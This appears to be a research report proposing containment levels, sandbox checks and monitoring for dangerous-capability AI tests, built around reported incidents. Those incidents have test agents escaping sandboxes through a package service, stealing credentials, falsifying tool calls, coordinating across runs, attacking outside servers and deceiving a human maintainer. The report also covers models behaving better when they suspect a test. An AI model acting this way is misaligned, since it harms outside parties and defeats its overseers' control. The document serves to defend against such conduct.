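| BDL-4 | How to make viruses from families that could cause human pandemics worse than their natural forms |

Some evidence suggests that withholding training data limits what a model can do. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus tasks because its training data left out viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, had a similar weakness, but it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity after researchers trained it further on viruses that infect people.

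A BDL doesn't correspond to a biosafety level, despite the similar names, so BDL-3 data doesn't imply a BSL-3 laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues also treat their categories as hypotheses. They assume that measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for training, but some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If that approach works broadly, the levels will need revision.

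Two features of the BDL scheme would suit model tests. BDL-0 carries no restrictions, so the scheme does not burden most researchers. For the most hazardous data, the preferred option is a "trusted research environment", where approved researchers bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. These environments block inbound internet traffic and control which software packages people install. The connection used to install packages also needs checking, as OpenAI's package service showed.

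Other schemes grade access to AI systems. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), a proposal from a security nonprofit, sorts biological AI tools by risk and describes how to verify that users are legitimate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) has three tiers, from educational systems that people may use anonymously to frontier models for vetted organisations.

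*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) comes closest to the subject, because it grades what outside evaluators can do with a model. At the first level, evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. At the third, they can also examine its internal activity and retrain it. These levels are a poor guide to how much containment a test needs, because even evaluators who only see outputs may be using a helpful-only model with its classifiers off. If they connect that model to a command line, it can attack other systems just as well as if they could see its weights.

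Developers have begun to separate their tests by risk. In August, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to sandboxes with stronger isolation, and kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them by hand. Its new rules for partners apply to hacking tests of models with reduced safeguards. Dividing tests by subject is a sensible first step, but a test's subject doesn't fully predict its risk, since OpenAI's first message board came from ordinary work. OpenAI's ranking of its riskiest workloads had left out ExploitGym.

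One advantage of fixed levels is that people choose the precautions before they have a result to protect. For AI in general, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies decide in advance how they will respond to each category of expected harm. The same principle can apply to a single test.

### Grading the run

The scheme assigns a containment level to each run, meaning a specific model, with certain safeguards missing, doing a specific task with certain tools. A level based on the model alone would often be wrong. A tester could give Claude Mythos 5.2 both multiple-choice chemistry questions and a simulated network to attack, and a level strict enough for the attack would waste effort on the questions. The model's name doesn't help in choosing a level either, because Anthropic sells the same model as Fable 5.2 with stricter filters.

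If many runs share an environment, the tester should grade them together as one batch, because a single fault can open all of them.

The scheme covers only runs with reduced safeguards. It assumes that the classifiers are off, so turning them off doesn't raise the containment level. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running without classifiers as standard for hacking tests, so their absence would do little to distinguish one such test from another.

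### Setting the level

The starting level depends on the worst the model could do to outsiders with its safeguards off:

- A model starts at Level 1 if it couldn't break into a well-maintained computer system or trick someone into letting it in.
- A model that could do either starts at Level 2. This probably includes every leading model now.
- An untested successor to a Level 2 model starts at Level 3.
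- A model with no comparable predecessor starts at Level 4.

The tester then counts how many of the following features the run has.

| Feature | When it counts | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened safety training | The training is absent, unfinished or deliberately counteracted | The model may lack the restraint that ended some of the 2026 attacks |
| Offensive task | The model has to attack something, even a simulation | Such tasks favour finding ways around obstacles |
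| Network access | The environment has any connection besides the one to the model | OpenAI's agents got online through a package service |
| Long run | A run can last more than eight hours | All seven of Anthropic's affected runs lasted at least ten |
| Many agents | More than 100 run at once, or any of them can leave files for others | OpenAI's agents shared tools and stolen logins |
| Training for persistence | The developer trained the model to keep going when a task is hard | OpenAI's persistent research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved |

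One or two features raise the level by one, and three or more raise it by two, up to Level 4. Each feature counts equally because nobody has the data to weight them properly, and because two people can easily agree on a count. This is crude, since an open network connection probably matters more than a ninth hour of running time.

A run without tools drops to Level 1 whatever its other features, because a model that can only return text can't reach another system by itself. This exception doesn't apply if the tester's software automatically executes code that the model writes, because the model then has a tool. Text alone can still be dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on tasks where it could cheat, and in tests that model gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Limiting who can query such a model and read its transcripts is a security measure, which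 a tester should decide on separately from the containment level.

A test with simulated tools can be contained as if the model had no tools. When Anthropic tested that same model's willingness to attack, a second model made up the result of every tool call. The sandbox the model broke out of and the companies it attacked were simulated, so nothing real was at risk. This is like killing a microbe before studying it, which is safer but leaves some questions that only a live sample can answer. A model that notices its tools are simulated, as GPT-6 Astra often did in AISI's simulations, may behave differently with real ones.

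For a leading model, the rules produce these levels:

| Level | What may run there |
|---|---|
| 1 | Text-only questions, including those to a helpful-only model |
| 2 | Agents of known capability, with none of the six features |
| 3 | Agents of known capability with one or two features; untested successors with none |
| 4 | Agents with three or more features; untested successors with any; agents of unknown capability |

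Each level needs its own barriers, from ordinary account controls at Level 1 to a sealed environment at Level 4. Level 4 therefore rules out open internet access. If a test seems to need both, the tester has to redesign it, for example by copying the necessary websites into the sandbox.

### Four runs on the scale

The table applies the scheme to four tests. The first two are typical examples, and the other two are the tests that OpenAI and AISI ran in July.

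| Run | Starting level | Features | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only biology test of a helpful-only model | 2 | Weakened safety training | 1, because it has no tools |
| Short offline coding test of a released model | 2 | None | 2 |
| ExploitGym on OpenAI's research model | At least 2 | Offensive task, network access, long runs, many agents, training for persistence | 4 |
| AISI's hacking test of Mythos 5 | 2 | Offensive task, network access, long runs, agents able to leave files for others | 4 |

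A dangerous subject doesn't always call for a high containment level. In the biology test, the answers might help someone make a weapon, so only a few vetted people should see them, but the model can't take any actions. If the testers add web search, as Anthropic's outside specialists did, the run combines weakened safety training with network access and needs at least Level 3. It would need Level 4 if nobody had yet tested the model's hacking ability.

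The coding test gets Level 2 rather than Level 1 because even harmless work can lead an agent to try to leave its sandbox, as Anthropic's tests with blocked tasks showed, so Level 2 needs a real barrier. At Level 2 and above, testers should also confirm that the model can complete the task as set.

ExploitGym has five of the six features. OpenAI could not have removed two of them, because the test was about hacking and the research model's persistence came from its training. To bring the test down to Level 3, OpenAI would have had to remove the package service, shorten the runs, and use small batches of agents that could not exchange files. Each change would also have made the attack on Hugging Face harder, and removing the package service alone would have closed the route the agents used.

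AISI's test reaches Level 4, which does not allow open internet access, so under these rules AISI could not have run it in that form. Without internet access, the agents could not have reached outsiders or found what earlier agents had left behind, which would have lowered the test to Level 3. Open access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is.

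The scheme predictably gives the July tests a high level, because those tests supplied much of the evidence for its features. A fairer trial would be to grade many past runs without knowing which ones went wrong. Many harmless runs would also get a high level. Most of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search were probably at Level 3 or 4, and the search found only six that had gone wrong. Containing so many harmless runs would be hard to justify if each run needed a new environment, but a tester can build one sealed environment and use it thousands of times.

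### When nobody knows what the model can do

The containment level depends on what the model can do, but the purpose of the test is to find that out. Biologists who alter a virus have the same problem, so they plan for the most dangerous result they might plausibly get. The best available estimate of an untested model's ability is its predecessor's ability plus a margin, so the new model starts one containment level higher than its predecessor.

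Developers already compare each model with the last one. In its report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model's biological abilities differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and that several of the older model's weaknesses remained. This comparison came after testing, but a developer choosing a containment level before testing has to guess how much more capable the new model will be.

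The size of a step depends on how people measure it. Anthropic gave two of its models 1,829 published software flaws to find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). That is a relative improvement of about 10%, but the share of flaws missed fell by 44%, from 18.7% to 10.4%. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in finding flaws. A developer choosing a margin should use the measure on which recent models have improved most, because an attacker needs only one flaw that earlier models missed.

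Testing more often makes the guess easier. Anthropic tests at several points during training, so the nearest predecessor can be an earlier checkpoint of the same model rather than the previous release. The developer can also start with text-only questions at Level 1 and simulated tools, then move to real hacking tests at Level 4. If the results are close to the predecessor's, later runs can drop a level.

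Sometimes the tests are inconclusive. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 before release but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly where the trend from earlier models predicted, relying partly on that trend and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. Such a judgement is reasonable grounds for removing the margin, but it is weaker evidence than a set of tasks that the model clearly can't do.

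This method could still fail if a model's abilities jump suddenly. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists possible sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its analysis. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the company's biology tests. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross Anthropic's next threshold, but doubts that a series of small comparisons will reveal a sudden jump before it happens.

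A margin of one containment level can't rule out the risk from an unexpected jump in capability over the predecessor model. It would help most if the jump is large enough to matter but too small for the model to defeat a sealed environment. For a model trained by a new method or at a much larger scale, the developer should assume it has no comparable predecessor and start at Level 4.

### Why good behaviour shouldn't lower the level

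Given recent results, a developer might want to lower the containment level for a model that rarely tries to escape. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports rates of 39% for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

This is a large improvement, and some of it is probably real. But a model may behave well because it suspects a test. Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity during automated audits and scores, from 1 to 10, how much such suspicion affects the model's behavior. A score of 6 or more means the suspicion influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts reached that threshold for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for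 Opus 5.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that its suspicion has no other effect. Then:

rate when unsuspecting = observed rate ÷ (1 − share of runs with suspicion)

With an observed rate of 3.1% and suspicion in 43% of runs, the rate in runs without suspicion would be about 5.4%, far below Mythos 5's 39%. Suspicion would have to affect about 92% of runs to hide a rate of 39%.

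The 43% comes from general audits, and a sandbox with an obvious weak point may be much easier to recognise as a test. The calculation also depends on suspicion making a model more careful, but believing that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 kept saying during its package attack, can make a model bolder. As cheema points out, Anthropic hasn't reported whether suspicion makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

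Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary in Anthropic's blocked jobs, but an outside tester saw it read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic reports this as a low-severity finding.

Even if the 3.1% rate is accurate, it is too high for testers to rely on instead of containment. In 10,000 similar runs, the model would reach outside its sandbox in about 310. The scheme therefore lowers the containment level only for conditions that a tester can check directly, such as the absence of tools. A low rate of bad behaviour is a good reason to release a model or choose it over another, but the barriers should be strong enough to contain the model in the runs where it misbehaves.

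### Pressure to choose a lower level

Higher containment levels take more time and money, so the people who want a test's results have a reason to understate its risk. Biologists have this problem even though they have committees and outside reviewers. AI developers are also under pressure to meet release dates.

A similar problem has already occurred with Anthropic's training environments. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones for human review, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

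The same remedy would suit containment levels. Software could read most of the six features from a run's configuration and calculate the level. The test team could raise that level freely, but could lower it only with the agreement of someone who doesn't depend on the results. If it is unclear whether a run has a feature, the feature should count as present.

A team could evade the thresholds by splitting 1,000 agents into ten batches of 100, or by restarting a 20-hour run every seven hours. To prevent this, the count of agents should include all those that use the same services during a test, even at different times, and the length of a run should include the total time across restarts on the same task.

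These rules can't prevent honest mistakes. Anthropic and Irregular both believed their environments were offline, so they would have recorded no network access. Most or all of the affected runs would still have been at Level 4 under the scheme, because they were long hacking tests of unreleased models. Basing the level on several features makes it less dependent on getting any one of them right.

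Developers can also require Level 4 for too many tests. Teams will then wait for scarce environments and press for exemptions, and small evaluators may stop testing. Bloomfield and colleagues want their data levels defined clearly and narrowly, partly to keep costs down. If most of a developer's Level 4 runs are uneventful, it should first try to remove features from them, such as an unnecessary connection or a shared login. It should raise the thresholds only if independent testers, given the same records, agree that the runs were safe for reasons other than luck.

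## Building the test environment and checking that it is closed

A containment level protects people only once someone has built an environment that meets it and confirmed that it works. Anthropic and Irregular never confirmed that their test environments were offline. OpenAI had several barriers, but its agents could bypass them through a single package service.

### Barriers that fail independently

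Many sandboxes are containers, which keep programs apart but share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything running on the machine, as METR's *Isolation Levels* explains. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

Even a virtual machine should not be the only barrier. In July, an OpenAI agent that had taken over its virtual machine tried to go online, and a separate network control stopped it. But the virtual machine and the network control both allowed traffic to the package service.

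A second barrier adds much less protection if the same fault can defeat both. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each barrier fails by itself, and s is the chance that something they share defeats them together, then:

chance that both fail = s + (1 − s) × p₁ × p₂

In a hypothetical case, two barriers each fail independently in 1% of environments. If they share no service, both fail in one environment in 10,000. If they share a service that defeats both in 0.5% of environments, that rises to about 51 in 10,000. At rates like these, removing the shared service would help far more than adding a third barrier that also allows traffic to it.

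OpenAI designed its new research architecture assuming that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code must run in virtual machines. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and an independent set protects the wider cluster. Further controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits. OpenAI also bars high-risk work from reaching the internet through another system. This last rule matters most, because the July containers already lacked a direct connection.

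Shared services and logins need the same attention. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk work can still reach. A stricter option is to give every run its own read-only copy of the packages it needs, so agents can't leave files there for one another.

The keys that give access to the model should also stay outside the sandbox. An agent with a key could call the model without going through the harness, and so escape any monitoring there. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how the institute's test software, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. METR's test platform, Hawk, also calls the model from a trusted program outside the sandbox and rejects any configuration that contains a key, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*.

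Several model providers offer web search or code execution that runs on their own servers, outside the sandbox, where the tester's network rules don't apply. METR advises testers to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access. Testers could easily overlook this in a biology test that otherwise involves only text.

The table compares four sets of published practices. The METR column describes "strict", the tighter of Hawk's two isolation levels.

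| | OpenAI's new architecture | Anthropic's requirements for partners | AISI's guidelines and new rules | METR's strict level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | A "hardened sandbox", with no method named | Containers or virtual machines, depending on risk | A hardened layer between the sandbox and the host's kernel |
| Internet access | Only a cached service for high-risk work | None by default | Only with a justification | None unless the tester approves it |
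| Network controls | Two independent layers | One permitted connection, to the model | Depend on the test | Rules for each sandbox, plus a block on surrounding systems |
| Credentials | No shared package login in new work | Model keys outside the sandbox | Test software calls the model from outside | Model keys outside the sandbox |
| Checks | Regular automated attacks by OpenAI's own models | Verification before every evaluation | Tasks correctly specified and solvable | Manual reading of the network settings |

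Anthropic's rule of one permitted connection is the easiest to check, but a partner could meet the requirement for a hardened sandbox in very different ways. AISI's guidelines provide a method for choosing the level of isolation instead of a fixed minimum. They have separate isolation ratings for the tools a model can use, the machine that hosts it and the network, and a senior owner and a technical lead make the decision. AISI takes the same approach in its Engineering Playbook, a guide for other evaluators that matches containment to the risk of the work. The weakness of separate ratings is that a test can have a strong barrier in one area and none in another, as in AISI's July test, where the virtual machines held but internet access was open.

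METR's strict level won't start a run if it can't apply one of its controls, and the others should copy this. However, Hawk uses the looser "standard" level unless the tester or operator chooses otherwise. None of Hawk's hardened layers supports a graphics processor (GPU). A tester can make an exception to strict for work that needs one, but the part of the sandbox that uses the GPU then shares the host's kernel. If the exception also involves untrusted code, METR suggests compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring, human approval of actions, or a dedicated machine.

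### Requirements for each containment level

The following minimum requirements adapt these practices to the four proposed containment levels. Like the levels, they are a proposal that nobody has tried.

| Level | Barriers | Permitted connections | Checks before a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account controls; no software executes the model's output | Tester to model | Confirm that automatic code execution and the provider's web tools are off |
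| 2 | Container with a hardened layer and no special privileges; model keys outside | Only to the model | Connection test for every batch; solvable task; scope in the prompt |
| 3 | Virtual machine; network controls outside it; no shared logins or writable shared services | Only to the model, or also to a short list of approved sites for reading | As Level 2, plus a trace of every reachable service and a supervised escape attempt after any change |
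| 4 | As Level 3, on dedicated machines, with a second network control under a different team; separate packages for each run | Only to the model | As Level 3, plus long escape testing inside a second sandbox and approval by someone who doesn't need the results |

At Levels 3 and 4, testers should also limit what an agent can learn from its surroundings. AISI asked an agent called OpenClaw to explore a sandbox whose only outside connections were to AI models. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name, and built a detailed picture of part of the institute's cloud systems and a timeline of its research. Some of the clues came from domain names in network settings and security certificates. Such details could help an escaped agent choose what to attack, and an agent could also use them to work out that it was in a test. Neutral names would remove at least the most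 obvious clues.

### Checking before every run

An environment that was closed last month may have gaps today. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear through human error, or when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. After July, Anthropic searched its recent internal tests for such problems. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software, but it found various configuration mistakes that models had used. None of them led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Such mistakes evidently happen even when no outside partner is involved.

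Anthropic now requires its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed. METR says that Hawk doesn't yet do this automatically, so testers should read the final network settings themselves before a sensitive run. Because settings show only what someone meant to permit, testers should also try to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox. They should then repeat the attempt from a machine they know is online, to make sure the test can detect an open connection.

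This simple test would have caught the fault behind all four of Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's environment would have passed it, because the way out was through a permitted service. To find such a route, testers have to list every service that the sandbox can reach and find out what each of those services can reach.

A failed connection is also weak evidence that an environment is closed. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but another succeeded about 35 hours later.

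Partners should therefore also have the model under test attack its own sandbox. In Anthropic's procedure, the model looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People watch closely, the environment has no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. These precautions are necessary because the model is told to attempt what containment should prevent.

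A short test can miss a rare escape. If a model finds a way out in one run in 10,000 on average, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1% in 100 supervised attempts and 63% in 10,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic therefore recommends long testing before a large evaluation. OpenAI plans to have its models attack its research environments continuously.

The next check is whether the model can complete the task. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. AISI is stricter and requires that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. The most convincing way to show this is to run a known solution in the environment the model will use. The environment also has to keep working throughout the run. One of Anthropic's targets shut itself down after 24 hours.

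The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved dominated the agents' message board, so removing them would probably have prevented much of the trouble. But a test made up only of solved tasks can't show that a new model is better than all earlier ones. Instead of removing the unsolved tasks, testers could run them separately, with shorter time limits and a way for the model to give up without penalty.

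Last, someone should read the prompt. Anthropic requires every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and to word the limits as instructions. If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, "you have no internet access" becomes false, but "do not access the internet" still applies. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents set no such limits. AISI had also left them out, because it had not thought them clearly necessary for models with safety training. Models sometimes ignore clear limits, so a good prompt can't justify a weaker barrier.

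Testers should also look up every name in an exercise. Two of Anthropic's incidents involved names that nobody had checked, one of a company and the other of a software package. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as ".test" and ".example" for this kind of use, and nobody can register names under them.

| Check | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to connect to the internet | Would have missed the indirect route | Would have caught all four incidents | Nothing to catch, because the connection was deliberate |
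| Confirm that the task is solvable | Would have flagged up to 198 tasks | Might have caught the target that shut down | Would have caught the prompts that made the task seem impossible |
| State the scope as an instruction | Might have reduced the number of attacks | Would have replaced a false statement and might have stopped Opus 4.7 | Would have supplied the missing limits, with uncertain effect on Mythos 5 |
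| Look up the names | No known effect | Would have caught two of the four incidents | No known effect |

Developers should carry out these checks themselves even when they buy an environment from a specialist, because one wrong assumption by a shared supplier can leave environments open at every developer that uses it. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the outside testing firm in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI traces the Hugging Face intrusion to its own package service, however, so the supplier does not fully explain these incidents.

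### Anthrax that laboratories believed was dead

Biologists have a similar problem when they kill a microbe so that others can study it with fewer precautions. If the treatment fails, the live microbe leaves containment labeled as harmless. This happened twice in quick succession with anthrax in the United States.

In June 2014, a scientist in a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta was preparing anthrax bacteria for a trial of a faster way to identify them. The scientist treated the bacteria with chemicals for ten minutes, then put a small amount on a plate to see whether anything would grow. The rest stayed in the chemicals. After 24 hours nothing had grown on the plate, and the remaining material went to BSL-2 laboratories, where staff handled it without the protection that live anthrax requires.

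The plates happened to stay in the incubator for another week. On 13 June, a colleague noticed anthrax growing on one of them. CDC first said that about 75 staff might have been exposed, and offered them monitoring or antibiotics. Nobody fell ill. CDC later judged it extremely unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live bacteria, because the material that left the laboratory had been in the chemicals far longer than the sample on the plate.

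CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014) gave the lack of an approved written plan as the main cause of the incident. The scientist had also used a method that nobody had approved for anthrax, and had moved the material without confirming that it was dead. The scientist used a dangerous strain even though a harmless one would have been good enough for the experiment.

The second failure was much larger. Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for research and for testing detection equipment. In May 2015, a private company in Maryland found that spores in its supposedly dead sample could still grow. By July, a Defense Department review committee had counted 86 laboratories that received live spores, in 20 states, Washington DC and seven other countries. The Government Accountability Office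 (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later put the total at almost 200 laboratories over 12 years.

The committee could not identify a single root cause, but it faulted the procedures for both irradiating the spores and testing them afterward. Military laboratories used different procedures, and research had not established which of them worked reliably. Dugway did test its batches for growth, but such a test examines only a sample. Suppose a laboratory tests 5% of a batch in which k live spores remain, scattered at random. Then:

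chance that the test misses all of them = 0.95ᵏ

When ten live spores remain, the test misses them about 60% of the time. A laboratory that ships many batches will eventually send out one that passed the test but still contains live spores.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 21 cases of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015. The federal programme that regulates the most dangerous microbes had reported only ten.

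That programme tightened its rules in 2017. A laboratory must now validate its method of killing a microbe and confirm the result with a test for growth. If some strains are known to be harder to kill, validating the method on one that is easier to kill isn't enough. A signed certificate must record the method and date, and a copy must go with the material to any recipient. Laboratories must also review their methods every year and after any change or failure.

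Evaluators could adopt most of these rules. A certificate for a test environment would name the exact configuration, the checks, their results and the person responsible. If Irregular had needed to sign one for Anthropic, somebody would have had to test the connection. The certificate should lapse after any change, such as OpenAI's rebuild of its package service, and when a new model is introduced, just as a harder strain requires new validation. Testers can also use an older, safeguarded model to find ordinary faults before they bring in the one they want to measure, just as CDC could have used a harmless strain.

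A clean result is less reassuring for AI than for spores, because a model may hold back if it recognises that it is in a supervised escape test.

### What a sealed test may miss

Sealing an environment can make a test less informative. If a model scores poorly only because it lacked the tools that AISI let its agents download, a developer may underestimate it and release it with too few safeguards. Invented targets can also make a test less informative. Anthropic says that hacking exercises commonly include realistic details so that the results reflect what a model could do in a real setting. A model that finds every name ending in ".test" may treat everything around it as inconsequential.

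How much a test loses by running offline depends on what it measures. Most of Anthropic's hacking evaluations already run without an internet connection. Testers can copy tools and documentation into the sandbox beforehand. They can also install real software there, so that the model attacks a copy rather than systems people use. An internet connection is hard to replace mainly when the test concerns the live internet, such as whether a model can gather current information about a target.

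The organisations now set different conditions for those cases. AISI requires a positive reason for internet access, which was previously the default, and is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks. OpenAI doesn't allow live access for high-risk work but may allow it for other research case by case. Anthropic will work with an outside evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which a model leaves its declared scope.

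Anthropic's condition seems too weak by itself, because it relies on a monitor to act in time. Mythos 5's malicious package was public for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. A limit on what an agent can send is safer, because it works even if nobody notices the attempt.

METR's strict level can enforce such a limit. When a tester approves a website by name, the agent can normally read from it but not upload to it. On GitHub, for example, it can copy public code but can't submit a change. If a site needs a login, a program outside the sandbox can add it, so the agent never holds the password. Rules like these would have blocked the package Mythos 5 published and the code change it proposed in AISI's test. They would not make every approved site harmless, since OpenAI's agents found working logins just by reading public data. Testers should therefore approve only the sites that the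 task needs.

Using realistic human targets also raises the problem of consent. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part. A model might more easily recognize a simulated maintainer as fake, but paid volunteers could play the part inside a closed environment. Companies that hire people to attack their live systems agree on targets and limits in advance, and an AI developer that needs a live target could do the same.

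Under the proposed levels, a hacking test with any internet access can stay at Level 3 only if the model's abilities are known and the run has none of the other four features. Otherwise it moves to Level 4 and loses that access.

Testers could measure how much this restriction affects results by running the same tasks twice on a well-understood model, once with live access to approved sites and once with saved copies. If the scores are close, the saved copies are probably good enough for testing its successors. If the live runs score much higher, testers would know roughly how far a sealed test may understate a new model's capabilities, and could allow for that when deciding which safeguards it needs.

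## Detecting a breach, stopping the test and reporting it

Even a carefully checked environment can fail, so testers also need to notice an escape and stop it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that they may have only hours to do so.

### Watching a run as it happens

Reviewing transcripts after a test takes less work than watching it live, and reviewers can search again once they know what to look for. Anthropic found all four of its incidents this way. But the January incident went unnoticed for at least six months, by which time a review couldn't prevent any harm.

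Anthropic has since built a classifier designed to detect a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting online. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks that action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asks its partners to run a similar monitor over the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to give the monitor a description of what is permitted in the exercise. Unlike the customer classifiers, such a monitor can let a permitted attack continue.

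OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

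OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its system flagging the activity, which may be some time after the agent acted. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep acting for an hour or more, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package was public. Anthropic's classifier avoids this delay for the actions it detects, but the tester loses the whole run if the alarm is false.

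According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been a great improvement, but it might not have protected everyone. Agents broke into the application hosted on Modal about 44 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, so an alert 25 hours ahead would have come too late for Modal's customer. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring based on this incident, so the estimate is a better guide to how the monitoring would handle a repeat of July than an unfamiliar kind of attack.

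Testers need more than one kind of monitor, since Anthropic found that one that reads transcripts afterward would have missed one of its incidents.

Agents may also attack the monitoring. OpenAI's agents stole credentials for a security tool and falsified some of their tool calls, although OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. It is adding sensors on the machines that host the sandboxes, as well as decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. A decoy could be a fake password that no legitimate task needs. Decoys should cause few false alarms, which matters because real breaches are rare. Suppose a monitor catches every breach but also wrongly flags one run in 1,000. At the rate in Anthropic's first search, 4.3 breaches per 100,000 runs:

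false alarms per real breach ≈ 0.001 ÷ 0.000043 ≈ 23

Someone who has dismissed 23 false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm too, even if it is real. The default response when nobody is sure is therefore as important as the monitor's accuracy.

### Who can stop a run

OpenAI pages safety, security and research staff at any hour for its most severe alerts, and they can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

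But if nobody answers the page, the agents keep running. In August, OpenAI was still working on a way to end a test automatically when staff don't respond within a short time. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Anthropic's classifier already ends the task without waiting for anyone.

After the alert of 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. A 30-minute rule could have paused the runs more than two hours before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But the alert concerned accounts for the package service, and staff connected it with ExploitGym only later, so they might not have known which runs to pause. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent at once. When the source is unclear, responders could also cut off the affected service.

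Ending a run doesn't remove what the agents have left behind. OpenAI's responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the research model and its derivatives until 25 July, and even then it missed a related checkpoint. Testers should therefore know in advance where every copy of a model is running and which accounts it can reach.

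The table adds monitoring and stopping to the four proposed containment levels. Like the rest of that scheme, these requirements are untested.

| Level | Monitoring | What stops a run | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs, with a sample reviewed afterward | The tester | The run continues |
| 2 | Automated review of every transcript within a day | The tester or anyone on call | The run ends at its time limit |
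| 3 | Live monitor that knows the scope and can block actions | The monitor pauses the run | The run stays paused |
| 4 | As Level 3, plus decoys and network sensors under a different team | The monitor ends the run and all others that share its services | Everything stays stopped |

Anyone on call should be able to stop a run at any level. At Levels 3 and 4, only someone who doesn't need the results should be able to restart it.

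### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had its best chance to apply such a rule two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. When responders traced the scan of the research network to ExploitGym agents, they learned that the alarm was real and that the test had failed to contain the agents, which were exchanging messages and reaching other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

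OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have thought that scanning was normal in a hacking test, and they had no sign that the agents had harmed anyone outside. They also seem not to have known about the forbidden internet access that another team had seen in May, or the administrator rights that agents had gained the day before.

OpenAI's current rule would have required a pause even without those facts, provided the alert counted as severe. The rule depends on whether an alert is false, and the responders had established that this one was true. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between separate runs, both of which the responders had found. Under Anthropic's rules for partners, the monitor should have ended the exercise as soon as the agents left its scope.

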